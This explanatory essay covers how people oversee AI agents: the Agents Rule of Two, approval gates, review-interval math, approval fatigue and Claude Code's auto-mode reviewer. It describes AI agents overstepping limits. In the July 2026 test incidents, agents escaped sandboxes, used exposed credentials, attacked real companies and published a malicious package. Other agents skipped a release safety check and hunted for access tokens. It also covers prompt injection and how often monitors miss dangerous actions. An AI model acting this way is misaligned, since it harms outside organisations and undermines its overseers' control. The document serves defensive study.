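Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule about combinations that aims to limit the damage from prompt injection. In a prompt injection, something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, contains instructions that the agent then follows. Meta considers this an unsolved weakness of all language models, so the rule assumes that some attacks will get through. It concerns three properties:

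- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

Within one session, an agent may have any two of these. If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision through a person's approval or another reliable check.

Meta's main example is an email assistant that reads messages from strangers (A), can search the user's whole inbox (B) and sends replies (C). A spam message could contain instructions to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one of the three properties prevents this attack but also limits what the assistant can do.

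| Property removed | How | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | The assistant processes mail only from trusted senders | Help with messages from strangers |
| B | It runs in a test environment without the real inbox | Its use as an everyday assistant |
| C | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft | Time, or automatic replies to strangers |

Suppose the user is a photographer who gets most new work through enquiries from strangers. The assistant needs access to the inbox to be useful, and it can't ignore strangers without losing the most important messages, so the remaining option is to require approval for each reply to a new email address. The restriction on C also has to cover URLs, since these can carry private data out. For a travel assistant with the same problem, Meta suggests allowing only URLs that come from trusted sources and none that the agent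 has constructed itself.

An agent can also swap properties during a session. It might research a topic on the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's internal files. The loss has to be permanent because what the agent read on the web stays in its context.

The rule's simplicity has drawn criticism. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram of three overlapping circles, in which any combination of two properties is labeled "Safe". The software developer Simon Willison, whose idea of a "lethal trifecta" helped inspire the rule, objected that untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm without any private data. A hijacked agent could fill a public forum with spam. Meta could answer that any system worth protecting counts as sensitive, which would give that agent all three properties.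 But then the protection depends on how well someone has identified the sensitive systems.

An agent with B and C shouldn't be called safe either. Meta's example is a coding agent that can change production systems but reads only trusted material. Such an agent can cause damage without an attacker. According to reports from the summer of 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 write access to a live database, and the agent wiped it by running a command meant for a disposable test database. The Rule of Two does nothing to prevent an agent from acting on the wrong target.

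Meta acknowledges most of this. It says the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to least privilege. It also concedes that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and that the rule suits background agents poorly because nobody is there to approve their actions. The rule is still a quick way to notice when adding a harmless-looking tool would complete a dangerous combination.

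### The test-environment incidents of July 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic test how well their models can break into computer systems, partly to decide what safeguards to build. They run these tests with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so they rely heavily on the sandbox to contain the models. In July 2026 both companies disclosed that agents in such tests had got into real organisations' systems.

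#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during a test. The testers believed that the agents could use the network only to install software packages through an internal service. But that service could reach the internet, and the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in it to get online and look for solutions to the test. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, which helped them get into the company's systems.

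Some of the access OpenAI had deliberately granted was also too broad. According to OpenAI's August technical report, many agents shared one credential for the package service. From May, agents that were supposed to work separately used that credential to leave each other notes on the service, without exploiting any flaw. Giving each agent its own download-only credential would have prevented this and made it easier to trace which agent had done what.

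OpenAI had several chances to notice. An internal team saw disallowed internet access in late May, and a security alert in June led responders to the test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the package service. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the flaws it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again by a different route. The intrusion into Hugging Face followed between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its tests until 20 July.

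Limits on access are tested hardest when an agent can't finish its task within them. In the Hugging Face incident, the tasks gave agents a motive to look for more access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their notes during the incident.

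#### Anthropic and Irregular

The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents, involving six runs, in environments belonging to the testing company Irregular. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, and the testers believed this too. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

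In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran before the public registry removed it about an hour later. An internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

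The instructions may have made things worse, because a model that believes it has no internet access has reason to treat any website it finds as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, where publishing the package would be wrong, but talked itself out of the idea. Opus 4.7's conduct is harder to excuse, because in all four runs it recognised that the company was real and carried on. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

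Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Companies run these tests in very large numbers, so even a rate this low can produce incidents. No one noticed the six at the time. The earliest dated from April, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July hadn't detected them either.

#### Two further cases

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) said that Irregular's misconfiguration had affected OpenAI's models as well. One of them also attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target's.

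The same statement covers tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools. The instructions listed the simulated networks the agents were allowed to attack, but not what they were allowed to do on the internet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public, and it registered accounts with outside services.

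| Test | Intended access | Actual access | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | Software packages only | The internet, and parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems | Unknown flaws in the package service |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's, with Irregular | A simulated network | The internet | A misconfiguration |
| UK AI Security Institute's | A simulated network, plus the internet for tools | The internet, including outside accounts | No stated limits on how to use it |

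#### What the companies changed

OpenAI is restricting its research systems to a short list of approved network destinations. High-risk work is no longer allowed to reach the internet, even through another service, with one exception for a controlled service that supplies stored copies of web content. Two independent layers of network controls surround each high-risk sandbox, so a single flaw shouldn't be enough to allow an escape. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits.

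Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and to keep access keys outside it. Before the real test, they should also have the model look for ways out, under close supervision and without internet access, to measure directly what it can actually reach.

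Anthropic also changed how it words the limits. Testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if a flaw in the sandbox allows access, whereas the old wording would then be false and mislead the model.

Better instructions can make an agent much less likely to use excess access. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise systems outside the test fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and instructions from its commercial products. But the agent still has the access, and over many thousands of runs even a small tendency to use it can matter.

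### Oversight that fits

#### Short-lived, narrow credentials

OpenAI's guide for companies recommends giving agents temporary credentials for each task instead of permanent passwords. It works roughly like this:

1. When someone requests a piece of work, the system creates a task token that records who asked, which agent is running and what the task permits.
2. When the agent needs something, its harness exchanges the token for a credential that covers one resource and one kind of action.
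3. The resource checks the credential and the agent's authority before it does anything.
4. The credential soon expires. If something goes wrong earlier, the operator can cancel it and stop the system from issuing more.

The harness keeps credentials out of the model's context, so the agent can't copy them into a file where another agent might find them.

Expiry protects mainly against later misuse, such as when someone finds an old token in a forgotten file. It does very little against a quick mistake. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a credential that lasted 15 minutes would have left enough time for it. A token that really could manage only web domains would have prevented the deletion.

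#### Separate identities and access logs

Giving an agent its own identity allows narrower permissions and makes the access log more informative. If an agent deletes the environment using an engineer's login, the log records the deletion under the engineer's name. If many agents share one credential, as they did at OpenAI, an investigator can't tell from the credential which of them acted. OpenAI's guide recommends a record that connects the person who made the request with the agent, the task, the action and its effect.

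The log can also show which permissions an agent never uses. Suppose an agent has permission for 40 operations but has used only 6 in the past three months. The other 34 permissions are candidates for removal. Some may be for rare jobs, such as restoring a backup, and the agent can request those when it needs them.

The incidents show that agents sometimes have far more access than their tasks require, but not how common this is. How often an agent uses a kind of access also doesn't always indicate how much that access matters. Amazon's triage agent almost always just reads data, but its few other calls could matter most.

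#### Separation of test and production

An agent working on a test system should have credentials that fail on the live one. A command sent to the wrong database then produces an error instead of an outage. Names and instructions protect less reliably. Irregular's fictional companies had names that belonged to real ones, and the agent that wiped the developer's database was running a command intended for a test copy.

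#### What narrow access costs

OpenAI wrote that its first fixes came "at the cost of research velocity", and in late August its largest planned reinforcement learning training run was still on hold. Anthropic had begun a wider security effort in April, before it knew of the incidents. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

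Restricting an agent's access means more setup time and interruptions for an ordinary user. With the network off, Codex can't fetch a missing software library until someone approves the request, and a user who tires of approving requests may switch to full access. Exceptions help, but each one needs its own testing. One example was OpenAI's package service, which let agents install software without an open internet connection. Having a second model judge the requests also reduces interruptions, as in Codex's automatic review and Claude Code's auto mode.

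## How often someone checks the work

Having a second model judge an agent's requests changes the reviewer but not the agent's permissions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the Codex version as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The timing of a check can also change without affecting permissions.

### Kinds of check-in

Suppose a shop owner has an agent that updates the prices on the shop's website every week. The owner could check its work in five ways.

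| Check-in | What triggers it | In the shop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | A rule about a kind of action | The agent holds each price change until the owner allows it | Many requests, most of them routine |
| Checkpoint | A fixed point in the work | The agent stops once it has drafted the whole price list | Problems can arise after the checkpoint |
| Escalation | The agent's own judgment | The agent asks which of two supplier lists is current | The agent has to notice the problem |
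| Interruption | A user who is watching | The owner sees the agent editing the wrong products and stops it | Somebody has to be watching |
| Review afterwards | The end of the run | The owner reads the list of changes in the evening | Customers may already have bought at the wrong price |

Safin and Balta explain that a checkpoint suits a step that people know in advance they will want to see. Escalation suits work where the agent is reliable on some inputs but not others, and nobody can predict which. If the agent escalates too often or too vaguely, users lose trust in it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that each request state what is at stake, ask something the person can answer in one line, list the options, recommend one, and explain why the agent can't decide. It also warns that an agent that keeps working while it waits may build on an action that the person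 then rejects.

Developers use several kinds of checks at once. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. They said they most often step in because the agent has misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% cited a risky command. Most developers (65%) wanted the agent to pause for changes to critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause for ambiguous instructions.

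The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents in real time and talked most about reviewing the output afterwards. Watching may often mean glancing at the screen between other tasks. Review afterwards also tends to cover only part of what the agent did. Most developers in Wu and colleagues' survey read the code, but only 20% log or audit the agent's actions. A command that exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

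### The best interval between reviews

Frequent reviews use up a person's time, and infrequent ones give errors longer to do damage. Suppose each review costs *c*, errors arrive at a rate of *r* per hour, and each error causes damage *d* per hour until someone finds it. With a review every *T* hours, reviewing costs *c*/*T* per hour. An error is equally likely to start at any point between two reviews, so on average it lasts *T*/2 hours before the next one. The total cost per hour is:

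*c*/*T* + *r*·*d*·*T*/2

The first term falls as *T* grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, −*c*/*T*² + *r*·*d*/2 = 0, which gives:

*T* = √(2*c*/(*r*·*d*))

If a review costs $5, an error occurs every ten hours on average (*r* = 0.1) and each error does $100 of damage an hour, the best interval between reviews is √(10/10) = 1 hour.

| Interval | Cost of reviews per hour | Expected damage per hour | Total |
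|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $20.00 | $1.25 | $21.25 |
| 30 minutes | $10.00 | $2.50 | $12.50 |
| 1 hour | $5.00 | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| 2 hours | $2.50 | $10.00 | $12.50 |
| 8 hours | $0.63 | $40.00 | $40.63 |

At the best interval, the two costs are equal. An interval twice or half as long adds only 25% to the total cost, so rough estimates of *c*, *r* and *d* are good enough. Because of the square root, the best interval grows more slowly than the agent improves, so an agent that makes a quarter as many errors needs review half as often.

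Engineers have used a formula since 1974 to decide how often a computer should save its work in case it crashes. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give the time between saves as the square root of (2 × the average time between failures × the time a save takes). According to *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013), the formula is a good first approximation whatever the statistical pattern of the failures.

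However, a reviewer can miss an error. If each review finds an error with probability *q*, the average error lasts *T*(1/*q* − 1/2) hours. At *q* = 0.5, that is three times as long as with perfect reviews. In the example, the best interval falls to about 35 minutes and the total cost rises from $10 to about $17 an hour. These figures are optimistic because they assume that a reviewer who has missed an error is just as likely to find it at the next review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

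The effort a review takes also depends on what the reviewer has to read. If they read only the work done since the last review, the reading time doesn't affect the best interval between reviews, because somebody has to read all of it eventually. Only the fixed effort of each review affects it, such as remembering what the agent was doing. But someone who reviews a growing report may have to reread the whole draft each time, so later reviews take longer.

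Luo and Ding (2026) prove in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* that reviews should start close together and then spread out. They assume that the agent's idea of what the user wants becomes less accurate the longer it works alone, and that each review is a greater burden than the one before. If all reviews were equally burdensome, the same reasoning would lead to even spacing.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested the timing of reviews on 48 people. The researchers had first watched eight people use agents. Most of the eight handled errors in the same four stages: they noticed that the result was wrong, went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, corrected it, and waited for the agent to redo everything after it. The researchers' model estimates how long each of these stages takes and how likely each of the agent's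 steps is to fail, then calculates which confirmation points minimise the total time.

The participants supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game, in runs of 8 to 16 steps. Runs with the model's confirmation points took 229 seconds on average, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the extra checks made the run 4.5% longer. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

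The time saved would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Every run in the comparison contained an error, but at the reliability the researchers assumed (for example, 91% per step over 12 steps), about a third of runs would contain none, and in those the extra checks only add time. But the model measures only time. If the agent had bought a non-refundable ticket, catching the mistake early would have been worth much more than a few seconds.

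### Damage that is complete at once

The interval formula assumes that damage grows until someone finds the error. If an error does all its damage, *D*, at the moment of action, the total cost per hour becomes:

*c*/*T* + *r*·*D*

The second term no longer contains *T*, so reviewing more often adds work without preventing any of the damage. A review may still reveal the cause and stop the agent from repeating the mistake. To prevent the mistake the first time, someone has to check before the agent acts.

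In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit, in a post since deleted, that Claude Code had removed 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. If the account in TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* is right, that was about 470 files a second. Even someone who checked the work every minute would, on average, not have looked until about 14,000 files were gone.

An approval gate is worth having if one approval costs less than *q*·*p*·*D*, where *p* is the probability that an action is harmful, *q* is the probability that the reviewer refuses a harmful action, and *D* is the damage a harmful action would do. Suppose an approval takes ten seconds of a person's time at $60 an hour, or about 17 cents, and one action in 10,000 would do $10,000 of damage. The expected damage is $1 per action, so a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions prevents 90 cents of expected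 damage for each 17-cent approval. The result depends heavily on *q*, which can be very low for human reviewers.

### How Claude Code users supervise it

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest study of how people supervise a coding agent. For Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions and measure each turn, which runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

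Users approve fewer actions by hand as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

Those two trends are compatible. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, but someone who has turned off approval requests has to watch the work and stop it when it goes wrong. A developer with good tests and a version history may also learn more from watching the results than from approving forty commands in a row. So an increase in auto-approval may mean that people are overseeing the work in a different way rather than overseeing it less, which is how Anthropic interprets the data.

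The data don't prove this, because they show only that both averages rise with experience, not that the same users turn off approvals and interrupt more. The interruptions also don't look much like safety checks. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder work that needs more input. Wu and colleagues found no sign in their survey that developers compensate for giving agents more autonomy. Developers who gave more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they didn't report using more safeguards.

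Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, so an agent that asks often on hard tasks can still fail to ask before a consequential action.

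The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It rose smoothly rather than jumping when Anthropic released new models, so greater capability probably isn't the whole explanation. Users may have come to trust the product more or given it more ambitious work. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled by mid-February.

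All of this evidence comes from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software, where results are unusually easy to test. Claude classified the sessions, and the researchers couldn't check the underlying data by hand because of privacy rules. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from users who wanted it from the start but found the setting later.

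More recent figures show even less manual approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests closely after approving many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the August figure is 97%. Even a perfect reviewer could have a rate this high, because most of the actions a coding agent requests are harmless. To find out whether people are reading the requests, someone has to insert one that they should refuse.

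Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why five out of six testers approved the command near the start. They may have learned to click through prompts long before the study. They may also have cared less than they would at work, because the environment wasn't theirs and they had no data to lose. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how a careful engineer treats a production database, but it is good evidence that showing people a prompt doesn't guarantee that they will check the command.

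In the earlier example, an approval cost 17 cents and a reviewer who caught 90% of harmful actions saved 90 cents. A reviewer who catches 13.6% saves less than 14 cents, which is less than the approval costs.

Approval prompts often leave out information the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31, a prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script.

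Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem much more careful when approving its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after the researchers accounted for how much each group used agents.

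Cutting prompts may not restore attention either. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote rules in advance for what an agent could do, could never do or had to ask about. They saw fewer prompts about actions that went too far, but approved a larger share of them. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, users had approved 133 at the prompt. So a history of approvals isn't good evidence that a company's staff trust an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work.

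If a reviewer's attention does run out, asking them to check every action can be less safe than asking them to check only some. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, reaching a minimum of 20% at the 65th. Over 125 deliberately difficult actions, sending the reviewer all of them let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through. Turan programmed the reviewer to tire, so the simulation can't show that real people tire this way or where their limit lies. But the testers' fall from 17% to 5% is in the same direction.

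Claude Code users pay attention to some check-ins. When Claude presents a plan, they reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permission requests. They may reject plans because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger. Still, they can judge a plan, and they see one per task.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a substitute reviewer, a separate model that decides whether an action may go ahead. Each action falls into one of three tiers:

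1. Claude Code allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with actions the user has already permitted by a narrow rule. It suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them through version control.
3. It sends everything else to the substitute reviewer, including commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

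The reviewer works in two stages. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the same material and decides whether to block it. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so they compare what the agent does with what the user asked for.

When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns the decision to a person, or ends the session if it is running where nobody can answer. The harness counts the blocks, so the agent doesn't have to recognise that it is in trouble.

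Anthropic tested the design on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own staff, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to tidy up some work as permission to overwrite the work's history.

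The 17% figure is very uncertain because it represents about 9 misses out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since Anthropic could include only overeager actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later. Actions that nobody noticed may also be harder for a model to recognise. The 0.4% figure is much more certain because it is based on 10,000 actions, although they all came from one company.

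Suppose a team's agents take 10,000 actions a week and one in 1,000 is overeager, a rate assumed here because Anthropic doesn't give one. Auto mode would block about 8 of the 10 overeager actions and let 1.7 through, with a confidence interval of 0.9 to 3. It would also block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions, so most of its blocks would be false alarms. After a false alarm, the agent usually makes one more attempt without interrupting a person.

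A person who refused only 13.6% of the 10 overeager actions would let between 8 and 9 through. Someone who read every action carefully might stop all 10, but at ten seconds per action this would take about 28 hours a week. Anthropic similarly calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run Claude without any checks, and arguably a step backwards for people who actually review each action.

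In the August study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that auto mode had allowed. Its performance stayed the same regardless of session length. Anthropic then made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August, and in October announced that it would extend this to most Claude apps. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

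Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and because a model graded the harm.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also asks for more independent confirmation. The company that sells the product designed or commissioned all of these tests.

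OpenAI has reported similar results for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions inside the company. Codex carried out 9,280 within its sandbox, where they needed no review. The substitute reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of those and asked a person about the other 3. With manual approval, a person would have had to review all 720. The reviewer refused 90.3% of a set of artificial overeager actions. It doesn't review what Codex does inside the sandbox, so the sandbox still has to exclude anything valuable.

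An autonomy profile should therefore record both who checks the agent and how often. "Reviewed before every risky action" could mean that an engineer reads each command or that a model refers three actions in 10,000 to the engineer.

### Counting the approvals a task needs

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose two measures of how much an agent depends on human approval. HITL load (for "human in the loop") is the total number of approvals an agent needs across the tasks it completes successfully. TCR@*k*, the task completion rate at *k*, is the share of all tasks that it completes with no more than *k* approvals each:

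TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with at most *k* approvals) / (all tasks)

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes three, which need 0, 2 and 5 approvals, and fails the fourth after 9. Its HITL load is 0 + 2 + 5 = 7. TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@2 is 50% and TCR@5 is 75%. Allowing more approvals doesn't raise TCR, because the agent can't complete the fourth task.

Kolluri and colleagues use these measures to study defences against prompt injection. Their software labels data as trusted or untrusted and tracks which data has influenced the agent. If the agent has read nothing untrusted when it decides on a consequential action, such as a payment, the software lets it proceed. Otherwise the action usually needs approval. The basic agent in their comparison has no labels, so it must ask for approval of every consequential action.

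They also built an agent called Prudentia that takes these rules into account when it plans. It avoids reading untrusted text unless the task requires it, in which case it can ask the user to endorse the text once. For example, an email may contain a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without asking for ten separate approvals.

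In tests with OpenAI's o3-mini model, the share of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks completed without any approval rose with each refinement.

| Agent | TCR@0 |
|---|---|
| Basic agent, which asks about every consequential action | 24.3% |
| The same agent with labels | 35.5% |
| FIDES, an earlier system that also hides untrusted text until the agent needs it | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

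The labels alone cut human-in-the-loop (HITL) load from 48.2 to 32.4 without reducing the number of tasks completed, and FIDES cut it to 18.8. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals compared with 36.8 for FIDES, although Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). In a second benchmark, where agents posted comments and voted on simulated websites, Prudentia needed no approvals. Those tasks never require the agent to read what strangers have written, so they are an easy case for this method.

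HITL load has to be read alongside the completion rate because it leaves out failed tasks. An agent could lower its load by failing the tasks that need the most approvals. HITL load also counts every approval equally, so endorsing an email with ten instructions counts as one, even though the user should read all ten before agreeing. The labels protect only against untrusted text, so an agent that misunderstands its user and pays the wrong supplier can pass every check without asking anyone.

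Accuracy doesn't show how much review an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

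## Who sets the agent's goals

A reviewer has to compare an agent's work with what the user asked for. This is harder when the agent has set part of the goal itself, as agents nearly always do because few requests cover every detail.

### From following instructions to starting tasks

Suppose a programmer wants an agent to clean up old branches. In Git, a branch is a separate line of changes to the code. Programmers keep some branches on their own computers and share others through a server, where colleagues may still be using them. The agent can decide very little about the clean-up or almost everything.

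| Step | What the programmer provides | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out listed steps | The names of three branches and the command to delete them | Nothing |
| Choosing means | "Delete the branches on my computer that are already part of the main code" | How to find those branches |
| Filling in unstated details | "Clean up old branches" | What counts as old, and whether to include shared branches |
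| Extending the task | The same request | To rename the remaining branches as well |
| Starting tasks | No request that day | When to clean up, and perhaps whether to |

A short request can leave an agent many details to fill in. If a programmer asks it to delete old branches, "old" could mean older than 30 days, 90 days or a year, and "branches" could mean those on the programmer's computer, the programmer's own shared branches or everyone's. That gives nine possible readings, and under one of them the agent would delete month-old work that a colleague still needs. The agent is filling in details when it picks one of these readings, but it is extending the task if it adds something that none of them includes.

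An agent can start work unprompted without setting its own goals. If the programmer schedules a clean-up every Monday and lists exactly what to delete, the agent is carrying out a standing request. If the agent schedules the Monday run itself, it has given itself a new task. An autonomy profile should therefore record who created the trigger and what the agent may decide once it starts.

### Four causes of dangerous actions

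In explaining the design of Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The examples in the table are invented.

| Cause | What goes wrong | How it could happen with branches |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | The agent understands the goal but goes beyond what the user would approve | It deletes colleagues' branches because they are old too |
| Honest mistake | The agent misjudges what its action will affect | It takes a shared branch for the programmer's own |
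| Prompt injection | Text that the agent reads redirects it | A note in one branch tells it to delete another |
| Misaligned model | The agent pursues a goal of its own | It deletes a branch that contains software for monitoring it |

Anthropic said when it published the list that it didn't see the fourth cause in practice. It tuned auto mode for overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had examples of both from its own use. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A third agent got a login error and searched the computer's settings for other access tokens. When a safety check stopped a software release, an agent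 tried again with an option that skips the check.

One way to distinguish an honest mistake from overeagerness is to ask whether the action would still have been wrong if everything the agent believed were true. If the job with the similar name had been the user's, cancelling it would have been what the user wanted, so that agent was mistaken about a fact. The agent that skipped the safety check would have been wrong even if the release was safe, because the decision belonged to someone else. A real case can involve both. In its log, Anthropic attributes one deletion of shared branches to a misinterpreted instruction but still counts it as overeager.

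Anthropic argues that the system should block the action whatever the cause. The cause still matters for preventing a repeat. Better information should correct an honest mistake, but an overeager agent may already have the right information and need a clearer limit.

### Permitted but not authorised

An agent's permissions are what its tools and credentials let it do, while its authorisation is what the user has agreed to. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to delete old branches, thinking only of the 12 on their computer. The server has another 40, which the agent can also delete because it uses the programmer's login. Deleting them would be within its permissions and fit the words of the request, but the programmer never agreed to it.

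Least privilege narrows the gap between what an agent has permission to do and what it is authorised to do, but rarely closes it. Authorisation changes with every request, while permissions also have to cover later requests, such as deleting a shared branch next week. The agent that searched for access tokens may only have been reading files it had permission to read. Anthropic's rule would still block the search, because those tokens could have been meant for a different task.

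Auto mode's reviewer therefore checks whether the user authorised an action, a stricter test than whether the action relates to the user's goal. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user authorises it. The reviewer treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not as an instruction to fix it.

### The matplotlib article

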